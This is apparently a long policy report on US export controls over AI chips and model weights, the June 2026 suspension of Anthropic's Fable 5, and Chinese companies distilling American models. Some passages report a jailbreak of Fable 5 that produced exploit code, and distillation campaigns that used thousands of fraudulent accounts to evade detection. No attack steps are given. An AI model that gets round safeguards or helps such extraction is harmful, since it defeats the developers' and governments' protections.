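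Chinese companies may also be able to rent chips in the US itself. The National Law Review points out that a chip in a US data centre has never been exported, so the rule does not cover it. Shenzhen University used this kind of access before the rule, spending nearly $28,000 to use Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, according to Yuan. A frontier developer would find it much harder to rent thousands of chips there unnoticed, and Washington could pressure the provider, as it reportedly did with Oracle.

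Better training methods let developers use fewer chips. DeepSeek seems to have matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of the training compute. But US companies can adopt many of the same methods, especially when Chinese developers publish them, and can use them on far more chips. Greater efficiency can therefore help Chinese companies reach a given level of performance, but it may not help them catch up with US companies.

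### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative. Chinese chips already work well for running models, but training models on them has been much harder, as Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*. Training requires more communication between chips, and a fault in one chip can interrupt thousands of others.

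In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had completed post-training of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). This is useful evidence that Ascend chips can train a very large model, but DeepSeek had already pre-trained this one, and pre-training would be a harder test.

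DeepSeek plans to make Huawei's newer Ascend 950 the main hardware for training its V5 model in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called the move to Chinese chips one of the company's biggest strategic bets and expects Huawei to catch up with Nvidia within a few years. The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Huawei should begin delivering the chips by early 2027.

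DeepSeek and Huawei have also been working on software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, so changing chips can mean rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) reports that in September DeepSeek described programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips and joint work on a system of 128 Ascend 950s. That system is far smaller than the clusters companies use to train frontier models.

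Chinese media estimates in The Standard give an idea of how the chips compare. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, they put the requirement at:

- 15,000 Nvidia B200s
- 30,000 Nvidia H100s or H200s
- 30,000 Huawei Ascend 950s
- 60,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs

An Ascend 950 would thus do about as much as an H100 and half as much as a B200. The totals are less informative because the estimates do not include a training time. At a third of peak speed, 30,000 H100s could perform 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 12 days.

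Huawei also has to make enough chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told Pak that Chinese chipmakers had not kept up with demand but that this could change in 2027 (*U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, 2026). Developers still tell him they prefer Nvidia.

US controls restrict Huawei's supply too. According to IFP, Huawei once used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the centre of a processor. The remote access rule also newly restricts foreign factories that make advanced chips for unapproved designers, which should make it harder for Huawei to do this again. But tighter US restrictions on Nvidia bring Huawei more customers. An economist at Hong Kong University told Pak that Chinese chipmakers now had the whole Chinese market, and called it great news for them.

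Huawei will probably reduce the effect of US controls before eliminating it. If DeepSeek successfully trains V5 on Huawei's Ascend chips, other developers will have a good reason to do the same, but they will compete with DeepSeek for the same supply.

### Models that are already public

None of these controls affects weights that are already public, although companies that host them still need chips. A local cloud company in Malaysia would need the same licence to import chips for K3 as for an American model.

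Chinese developers can also save computing power by training an existing model further, as Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro and the Huawei-led team did with DeepSeek's model. This lets them keep improving their existing models for a while even if they cannot get enough chips to pre-train new ones. The controls still constrain them, because further training can also take many chips.

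## Can the United States control exports of its own models?

The US government can cut off foreign access to a closed American model, and it did so for 18 days in June 2026. It has not tried to require a licence for publishing a model's weights. US export rules exempt published technology, and a court might treat a licence requirement as censorship. Even a lawful requirement would not affect Chinese developers, who publish the strongest open-weight models.

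### The 2024 bill and the AI Diffusion Rule

In May 2024, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House of Representatives introduced a bill to give the Commerce Department express authority over exports of AI systems. Al Arabiya reported that Biden administration officials had helped draft it so that future controls would survive a legal challenge. The sponsors also wanted to remove limits in emergency-powers law that made open models harder to control.

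Chinese developers relied heavily on American open models at the time. Most Chinese models were built on Meta's Llama, according to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research lab quoted in Chinese state media. A US control on open weights might have slowed those developers down. The case for such a control is weaker now that some American companies, such as Cursor, build on Chinese models.

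The bill did not become law, but BIS acted under its existing powers. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for its limits on chips, also added model weights to the list of controlled items. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a figure China has since used in its own draft. Epoch AI estimates, with some uncertainty, that GPT-5 was trained with about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so even that model may have been below the threshold.

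Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to almost any country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally have refused one for countries outside a short list of allies, according to the National Law Review. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) would have let companies from the allied countries receive weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met certain security standards.

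BIS also claimed authority over weights trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls. A Chinese company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia would therefore have needed an American licence to send the weights to China.

| Type of model | Licence needed to export the weights? |
|---|---|
| Closed, trained in the US, above the threshold | Yes |
| Closed, trained abroad on US-controlled chips, above the threshold | Yes |
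| Closed, below the threshold | No |
| Open-weight, any size | No |

BIS exempted open-weight models because it thought the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post on the policy). The word "currently" left BIS room to change its mind.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that officials received instructions not to enforce it and that a formal notice would follow. The notice took 18 months, and until then the text stayed in the regulations and BIS could have started enforcing it again without warning. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was itself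 a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

BIS removed the entry for model weights on 19 November 2026, in the same document as the remote access rule, according to Morrison Foerster. One restriction on weights remains in the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China. Cloud companies that receive those chips must promise not to transfer model weights trained on them.

### The June 2026 letter

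On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the version for general use, had strong filters to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations to defend their systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way past Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

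At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreign persons anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees in the US, but not permanent residents. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

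The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it made the model usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

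In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had written code to exploit a vulnerability. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model Anthropic later tested could do the same, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If so, foreigners who lost access to Fable could have got the same help from a Chinese model. But Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and one exploit does not show what else a user might have done with a jailbroken Fable.

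On 26 June, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The exemption included the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. About 100 organisations reportedly regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

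Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security.

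### The legal basis, and what stayed secret

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a licence, effective immediately and without public comment. BIS has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Lutnick's letter covered every foreigner, which was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

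The government never officially published the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A BIS regulation allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

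The regulation on military intelligence is a weak basis for a ban that also covered Canadians. Commerce could reply that a user in Canada can pass answers on to China, and that Anthropic did not know who its users were.

It is also doubtful whether using a model through an API counts as an export. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Fable users receive the model's answers but not its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it a stretch to treat this as a "release" of the model's technology, the term the export rules use.

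The government could point to distillation, which does not require access to the weights. Harvard Law Review counters that BIS does not treat giving a foreigner in the US the runnable version of ordinary software as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to block the whole model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.

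Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which ended most of what Legion had asked the court to undo.

Commerce also explained little of its reasoning. By Anthropic's account, the letter did not describe the security concern in detail, and officials presented their evidence only verbally. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) notes that the government published no standard for imposing or lifting the controls. Other developers therefore cannot tell what sort of jailbreak would lead to the same controls.

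BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and did not need review by other departments. He named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

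### Why published weights are harder to control

BIS could at least argue that its rules still covered Fable 5, because Anthropic had kept the weights private. Publishing a model's weights normally takes them outside those rules.

The government's best reply is that BIS wrote the exclusion for published technology and can narrow it, as it already has for some encryption software. BIS might also send a developer an "is informed" letter before the developer publishes the weights. But BIS would then have to argue that publishing is an export that needs a licence, which is difficult when its own regulations exempt published technology. A new rule that specifically covered weights would be easier to defend.

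Another protection comes from the Berman Amendment to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, but the amendment protects trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. Published weights are arguably informational materials too, since they are a file of numbers that anyone can read and copy. Legion made a similar argument about Fable and its answers.

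Commerce can avoid this problem by relying on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such exemption. It could also argue that people use weights to run a machine and don't read them for information. The amendment is a bigger obstacle to measures based on the emergency law itself, including the ICTS authority. The sponsors of the 2024 bill wanted to remove that obstacle to controls on open-source AI.

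The First Amendment's protection of free speech would apply whichever statute Commerce used. The argument for applying it comes from lawsuits over encryption in the 1990s, when programmers needed a licence to post certain code online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained its publication. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court could rule again.

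In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it said judges should consider what the code does, and it pointed to a less demanding test than the one for restrictions on ideas. *The Open Weight Paradox* goes further than these cases in saying that courts would apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, to limits on publishing code.

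The government's strongest reply is that weights resemble speech less than source code does. Programmers write source code partly so that other people can learn from reading it. Nobody can learn much by reading billions of weights, which mainly make a computer perform tasks. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish.

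No court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. A licence requirement would probably have a better chance of surviving a free speech challenge if it covered only models that had shown a specific dangerous ability in tests, and if developers could get a quick decision and appeal against it. A requirement based on training compute alone would be harder to justify, because large models are not necessarily dangerous.

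### What model export controls can achieve

Export controls work best on closed models, because the developer can cut off access immediately. But a developer that doesn't know its users' nationality can't block only the foreign ones. Even if it started checking, a determined foreign user could borrow an American's account.

Controls that cover a company's own staff are especially disruptive. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that as many as 70% of technical staff at leading US labs are foreign-born and concludes that the ban locked out most of the labs' engineers. That probably overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents. But as Rozenshtein points out, the ban may still exclude people needed to fix the safeguards.

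The threat of another letter also gives the government influence over new releases. In June, President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June a second developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for Data Innovation warns that companies may disclose fewer vulnerabilities if disclosure can lead to a recall.

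Lohn (2026, *Andrew Lohn Testimony*) told a congressional commission that China may want to steal American weights both to help its own industry and to undermine US companies' markets. Export controls can protect weights from theft only indirectly, because a thief would ignore a licence requirement. BIS can, however, require companies to guard their weights better as a condition of exporting them. The AI Diffusion Rule set such a condition for recipients headquartered in allied countries, until BIS removed the provision.

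Protecting a model's weights does not stop a foreign user from getting dangerous answers through an API. Just Security gives the example of someone in a restricted country who uses an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. To prevent that, the developer has to filter answers or refuse the customer.

Controls on American models do not affect copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. A licence requirement for open weights would apply to US developers such as OpenAI, which publishes gpt-oss. To restrict who received a model, developers would have to check every user's identity. An article in Just Security argues that this would destroy open access and do little to reduce the risks from abroad. Many foreign users could choose a Chinese model instead. After the June letter, rival developers quickly advertised models that Washington could not switch off.

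The case for a licence requirement would be stronger if a US company planned to publish a model far ahead of every Chinese one in a dangerous capability. Refusing the licence would delay public access to that capability, by about four to eight months if Chinese developers stayed that far behind and kept publishing their best models.

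## Can the United States stop distillation by enforcing intellectual property?

Intellectual property law is unlikely to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Copyright probably doesn't protect a model's answers, and it is unsettled whether trade-secret law does. US courts also have little power over a company with no assets in the United States. Sanctions and export controls could hurt these companies more, but the US government does not appear to have used either over distillation so far. AI companies' safeguards have had some success, but they also burden ordinary customers.

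### How one model learns from another

To distill a model through its API, a developer collects a large set of prompts, such as programming tasks, and sends them to the teacher. It saves the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains the student to reproduce the rest. For a prompt *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on, training reduces the quantity

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y<sub>t</sub>* | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>),

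where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer after seeing the prompt and the tokens before it. *L* is small when the student would probably have written the same answer. Pre-training uses the same calculation, but on general text instead of examples of a particular skill.

Distillation is efficient because the student model can learn from every step of a worked solution. In reinforcement learning, a model may have to attempt a hard problem many times, often with feedback only on whether its final answer was right. Distillers therefore especially want the teacher model's reasoning, which closed developers usually hide or summarise.

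In its 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1*, the DeepSeek team compared distillation with large-scale reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The copy trained with reinforcement learning solved 47% of the problems from a mathematics competition. The distilled copy, trained on only about 800,000 examples produced with R1, solved 72.6%. But the team concluded that going beyond the current frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

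A student model does not necessarily learn everything its teacher can do. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the students' answers, but the students had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. They improved little on tasks the examples did not cover, and their factual knowledge stayed weak.

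Anthropic has since found that skills can spread further. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distillation substantially improved students' reasoning, coding and use of tools. It also reports that distillation could help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the examples contained little about those subjects. The report gives no figures. The two findings are compatible because the 2023 students were small and learned mainly from finished answers, whereas a strong student that learns how to reason can apply that reasoning to knowledge it already has.

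Developers still have to give the student that knowledge through pre-training, which takes most of the computing power. They also have to design a model that runs efficiently, which they cannot learn to do from another model's answers alone. A student that only imitates its teacher will rarely surpass it, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's top score on command-line tasks suggests that Moonshot did more than copy one teacher.

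A teacher model can also help with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which supplies the rewards this kind of training needs. Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, also used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests. This makes it hard to separate what a Chinese company copied from what it developed itself.

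### The accusations

OpenAI began privately raising the issue of distillation with US officials after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026 it sent a House committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American research. OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, according to *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, a Reuters report in The News.

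Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them. The last column of the table uses an illustrative figure of 2,000 tokens per exchange, which does not come from Anthropic.

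| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Tokens at 2,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July | 302 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 53 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | 26 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 25 billion |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 7 billion |
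| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 0.8 billion |

The total is slightly more than 200 million exchanges. On the same assumption, 200 million would contain

200,000,000 × 2,000 = 400,000,000,000 tokens.

If Kimi K3 trained on 32 trillion tokens, 400 billion tokens would be about 1% of its training data but an enormous amount for post-training. DeepSeek used far fewer examples to distill R1 into smaller models, one for every 250 of these exchanges.

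No single company had all of this material, and some of it was of little use for training. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. The length of an exchange could also be very different from 2,000 tokens, because a coding agent may send a long document or a whole program with each request.

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns by comparing internet addresses, account details and other technical records. It matched some of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details make the accusations credible, but outsiders cannot check the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips.

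The US government backed the main accusation in September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. They also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data it had obtained through distillation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies believed that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but they did not say that it had directed them.

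"Core" is a poor description of a whole model because so much depends on pre-training, though it may fairly describe how some of these companies do post-training.

A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. The embassy had answered earlier accusations by saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web.

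### Did Moonshot distill Fable 5?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a more specific accusation in July 2026, days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. He wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, using an internal platform built to avoid detection. He did not publish the information. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that Moonshot had not yet responded.

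There is other evidence that K3 learned from Claude. After Moonshot AI released K3, users shared a screenshot in which the model called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, then found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. However, K3 could have learned this from an older Claude model or from Claude's answers on public websites, so it does not show that Moonshot used Fable.

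Given the dates, Fable is unlikely to have contributed much to K3. Fable 5 came out in June and was offline for much of that month, so the public had been able to use it for only about 18 days when Moonshot began selling access to K3. ChrisGPT, a pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV, says Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May.

That does not rule out a late contribution. Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so a company could collect a lot of material in 18 days. But Moonshot would also have needed time to train K3 on the answers and test the result.

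Anthropic's own account also gives little support to Kratsios's claim about Fable. In September, Anthropic said that most of the Moonshot requests it examined went to Opus, an older and weaker line of models, and the only attempt to distill Fable it described was by Z.ai. Moonshot probably distilled Claude, but the claim about Fable remains unproven. Kratsios also said in his post that Moonshot had obtained servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used more of them in Thailand. If he is right, gaps in the chip controls also contributed to K3's quality.

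### Contract and copyright

A developer's simplest legal claim would be for breach of contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit customers from using their models to develop competing ones. Hulse, Newby and colleagues, in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection*, think unauthorised distillation would probably break these terms, but doubt that the available remedies would adequately protect the developer's investment.

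A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and many of the accounts belonged to resellers. SenseTime, another company in Anthropic's September disclosure, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic would find it easier to sue the reseller than the company that trained on the records. It would also have to estimate its losses by working out how much of the student model's quality came from Claude.

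Anthropic would have the best chance of collecting money from Alibaba. In a June letter to lawmakers, it pointed out that Alibaba is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and does business in the US. If Anthropic won a judgment and Alibaba refused to pay, a court could seize Alibaba's US assets, whereas a company with no US assets could ignore the judgment.

Copyright is an even weaker tool against distillation. A distiller does not copy the teacher's software or weights, and American copyright requires a human author, which most AI answers lack. IIPLA's *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation Practices* warns that extending copyright to those answers would cause wider commercial problems. For instance, it could become unclear whether a business owns a report that Claude wrote for it.

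AI companies may not want stronger copyright either, because several are defending their right to train on books and websites without permission. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* acknowledges that this exposes them to a charge of hypocrisy when they complain about distillation.

Patents protect inventions, so a developer would need to show that the distiller had used a patented method. Hulse and colleagues are fairly optimistic about patents for companies that plan ahead. IIPLA considers patents a poor fit, because a distiller can imitate what a model does without using the methods that produced it.

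### Are a model's answers trade secrets?

Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Weights on a private server fit this definition well. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), companies rely on trade secrets and contracts to protect weights because copyright and patents are unlikely to cover them.

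The law is harder to apply to distillation because the distiller never sees the weights. American law also allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes a company that pays for API access and studies the answers as similar to one that buys a competitor's machine and takes it apart.

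An AI company has two good replies. First, reverse engineering is lawful only if the person obtained the product honestly, and the federal statute counts misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret. Opening thousands of accounts under false names looks like misrepresentation. Second, the company can argue that the distiller was after the model's internal reasoning, which the company had tried to hide, and not just the answers any customer could see.

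The claim would therefore be strongest against a Chinese company that had used fake accounts to extract hidden reasoning, and weakest against an ordinary paying customer that had trained a model on visible answers. Even in the strongest case, the AI company would have to convince a court that many separate pieces of reasoning, each produced for a stranger, together amounted to a secret.

The AI company might do better to sue an American cloud company that hosted the student model, since the statute also covers people who use a secret when they have reason to know that someone obtained it improperly. A judge could order the cloud company to stop hosting the model, but the AI company would first have to prove that the model's weights contained its secret.

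Criminal charges would also be hard to enforce in China. According to Just Security, prosecutors could use the federal law against unauthorised computer access, which may suit cases involving false credentials better than trade-secret charges. An indictment would make it risky for the accused engineers to travel abroad, but China would not hand them over for trial.

### A case at the International Trade Commission

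The International Trade Commission (ITC), a US agency, can block imports made with stolen trade secrets. US customs officers enforce its orders at the border, so a complainant does not need to collect damages from a company abroad. *Why the International Trade Commission Might Be the Best Forum* (Schmidtlein, Gosma and Kim, 2026) argues that companies underuse the ITC in cross-border trade secret disputes. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), a federal appeals court confirmed that the agency could act even when the theft took place in China.

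The same court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the ITC's power over imported "articles" covers physical goods but not data sent over the internet. Under that ruling, the ITC could not stop an American from downloading Kimi K3 or stop Moonshot, in China, from answering Americans' API requests. The law firm Finnegan describes the ITC's exclusion and cease-and-desist orders as powerful, but the ITC can issue them only if its jurisdiction covers the product.

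A complainant could get around the ruling if someone imported a physical product with the distilled model installed, such as a robot or a laptop. The complainant would still have to prove that the model contained a trade secret. ITC cases usually take more than a year, and Moonshot replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro in about three months, so the ITC might issue an order after customers had switched models.

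### The October 2026 sanctions

The US has imposed intellectual property sanctions on a Chinese AI company, but over the theft of confidential documents rather than distillation. On 19 October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and four other organisations. Zhisuan's founder, Linwei Ding, is a former Google engineer who took thousands of pages of confidential documents about Google's AI technology.

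In January, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). The judge later dismissed the espionage convictions and sentenced Ding to about a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

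The State Department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law that covers "significant theft of trade secrets". It also sanctioned MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had invested in Zhisuan, and three organisations linked to it. The Treasury's notice, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), freezes the US property of one MiraclePlus fund and prohibits almost all transactions with it, apart from importing goods.

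Ding took internal documents, so nobody in this case had to decide whether a model's answers are trade secrets. The case is therefore a poor precedent for sanctioning Moonshot or DeepSeek under the same law, an approach that Just Security calls legally uncertain and does not recommend as a first step. But the sanctions on MiraclePlus should worry investors, because they show that the US may punish investors for what a company they fund has done.

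China's commerce ministry threatened "necessary measures" in response and denied that the country's AI progress had anything to do with stolen trade secrets.

### The DeepSeek listing that Washington held back

The US government can avoid many of these legal questions by using national security powers. BIS can add a company to the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe the company is acting against US security or foreign policy interests, without proving that anyone stole a trade secret. A Just Security article argues that Anthropic's evidence already meets this standard for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

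A US government committee approved blacklisting DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies in 2025. The Trump administration then held off to avoid a dispute with Beijing, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. US officials had accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services, so blacklisting it would not have been simply a punishment for distillation. By mid-October 2026, the US had not blacklisted any company over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

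Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American chips such as the H200, but would not prevent it from collecting Claude's answers. BIS listed Z.ai in January 2025 over its alleged work for the Chinese military. About 18 months later, Anthropic counted 3.4 million exchanges between Z.ai and Claude in 17 days. Z.ai has also continued to release new models.

Just Security proposes going further, with sanctions in two stages. The president would first create a sanctions programme for the misuse of American AI, aimed at the engineers and resellers responsible and at the AI companies' access to US cloud services. If the distillation continued, the government would freeze the companies' US assets and prohibit Americans from dealing with them.

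Full sanctions would seriously threaten Moonshot, which wants American cloud companies to pay it a share of their revenue from K3. They would matter less to a company that earns nearly all its money in China. The larger risk for Washington is that Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of the rare earths that American manufacturers need. That helps explain why an administration willing to sanction a little-known start-up has been reluctant to list DeepSeek.

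### Proposals in Washington

In an April 2026 White House memo, Kratsios accused Chinese organisations of copying American models on a large scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The government said it would share information with AI companies, help them develop better defences and "explore" ways to hold the distillers accountable. Uren, in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026), mocks the last promise as a commitment only to consider measures.

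The AI Cyber Defense Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in October, would be similarly mild. The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026) reports that it would give the government's standards agency 180 days to work with companies on a definition of a distillation attack and voluntary standards for preventing one. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports one sponsor's complaint that distillation rewards stealing over innovation, but the bill as reported includes no penalty for it. An agreed definition could still help companies compare evidence and might later support a law that punishes distillers.

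In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) supports a different House bill, H.R. 8283, combined with additions to the Entity List. She expects this to give American companies more time to develop their models safely. Congress could also bar distilled models from the US market, which would require a way to identify them.

Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies has recommended making it a crime to deliberately distill a model in breach of its terms of service. That would settle some of the uncertainty about trade secrets, but it would let AI companies decide through their terms what counts as a crime. An American student who trained a small model on Claude's answers could face prosecution, while engineers in China would remain beyond the reach of US prosecutors. Congress could reduce that danger by limiting the offence to large campaigns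 that use false identities.

### What AI companies can do themselves

AI companies can act faster than courts. Anthropic looks for unusual patterns of requests, closes suspicious accounts and shares what it learns with competitors and the government. It can require customers to prove their identity. Claude also gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training other models.

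These measures have had some effect. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distill Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Z.ai then switched to Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker. A distiller blocked from a company's best model can therefore still find a good alternative, especially if the company's competitors are less careful.

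Uren doubts that any partial restriction will work for long, because distillation is a by-product of a larger grey market. Students, programmers and hobbyists in China pay resellers for access to American models, and some resellers also sell records of the conversations to AI developers. The resellers would still have customers even if every Chinese AI company stopped distilling. Uren thinks the June export controls on Fable probably prevented distillation, but only because they cut off everyone's access.

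Stronger safeguards also make the models worse for legitimate customers. Identity checks take time and discourage people who want privacy. A programmer who sees only a summary of Claude's reasoning may find it harder to work out why an answer is wrong. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing certain earlier parts of a conversation, which some developers do for ordinary reasons.

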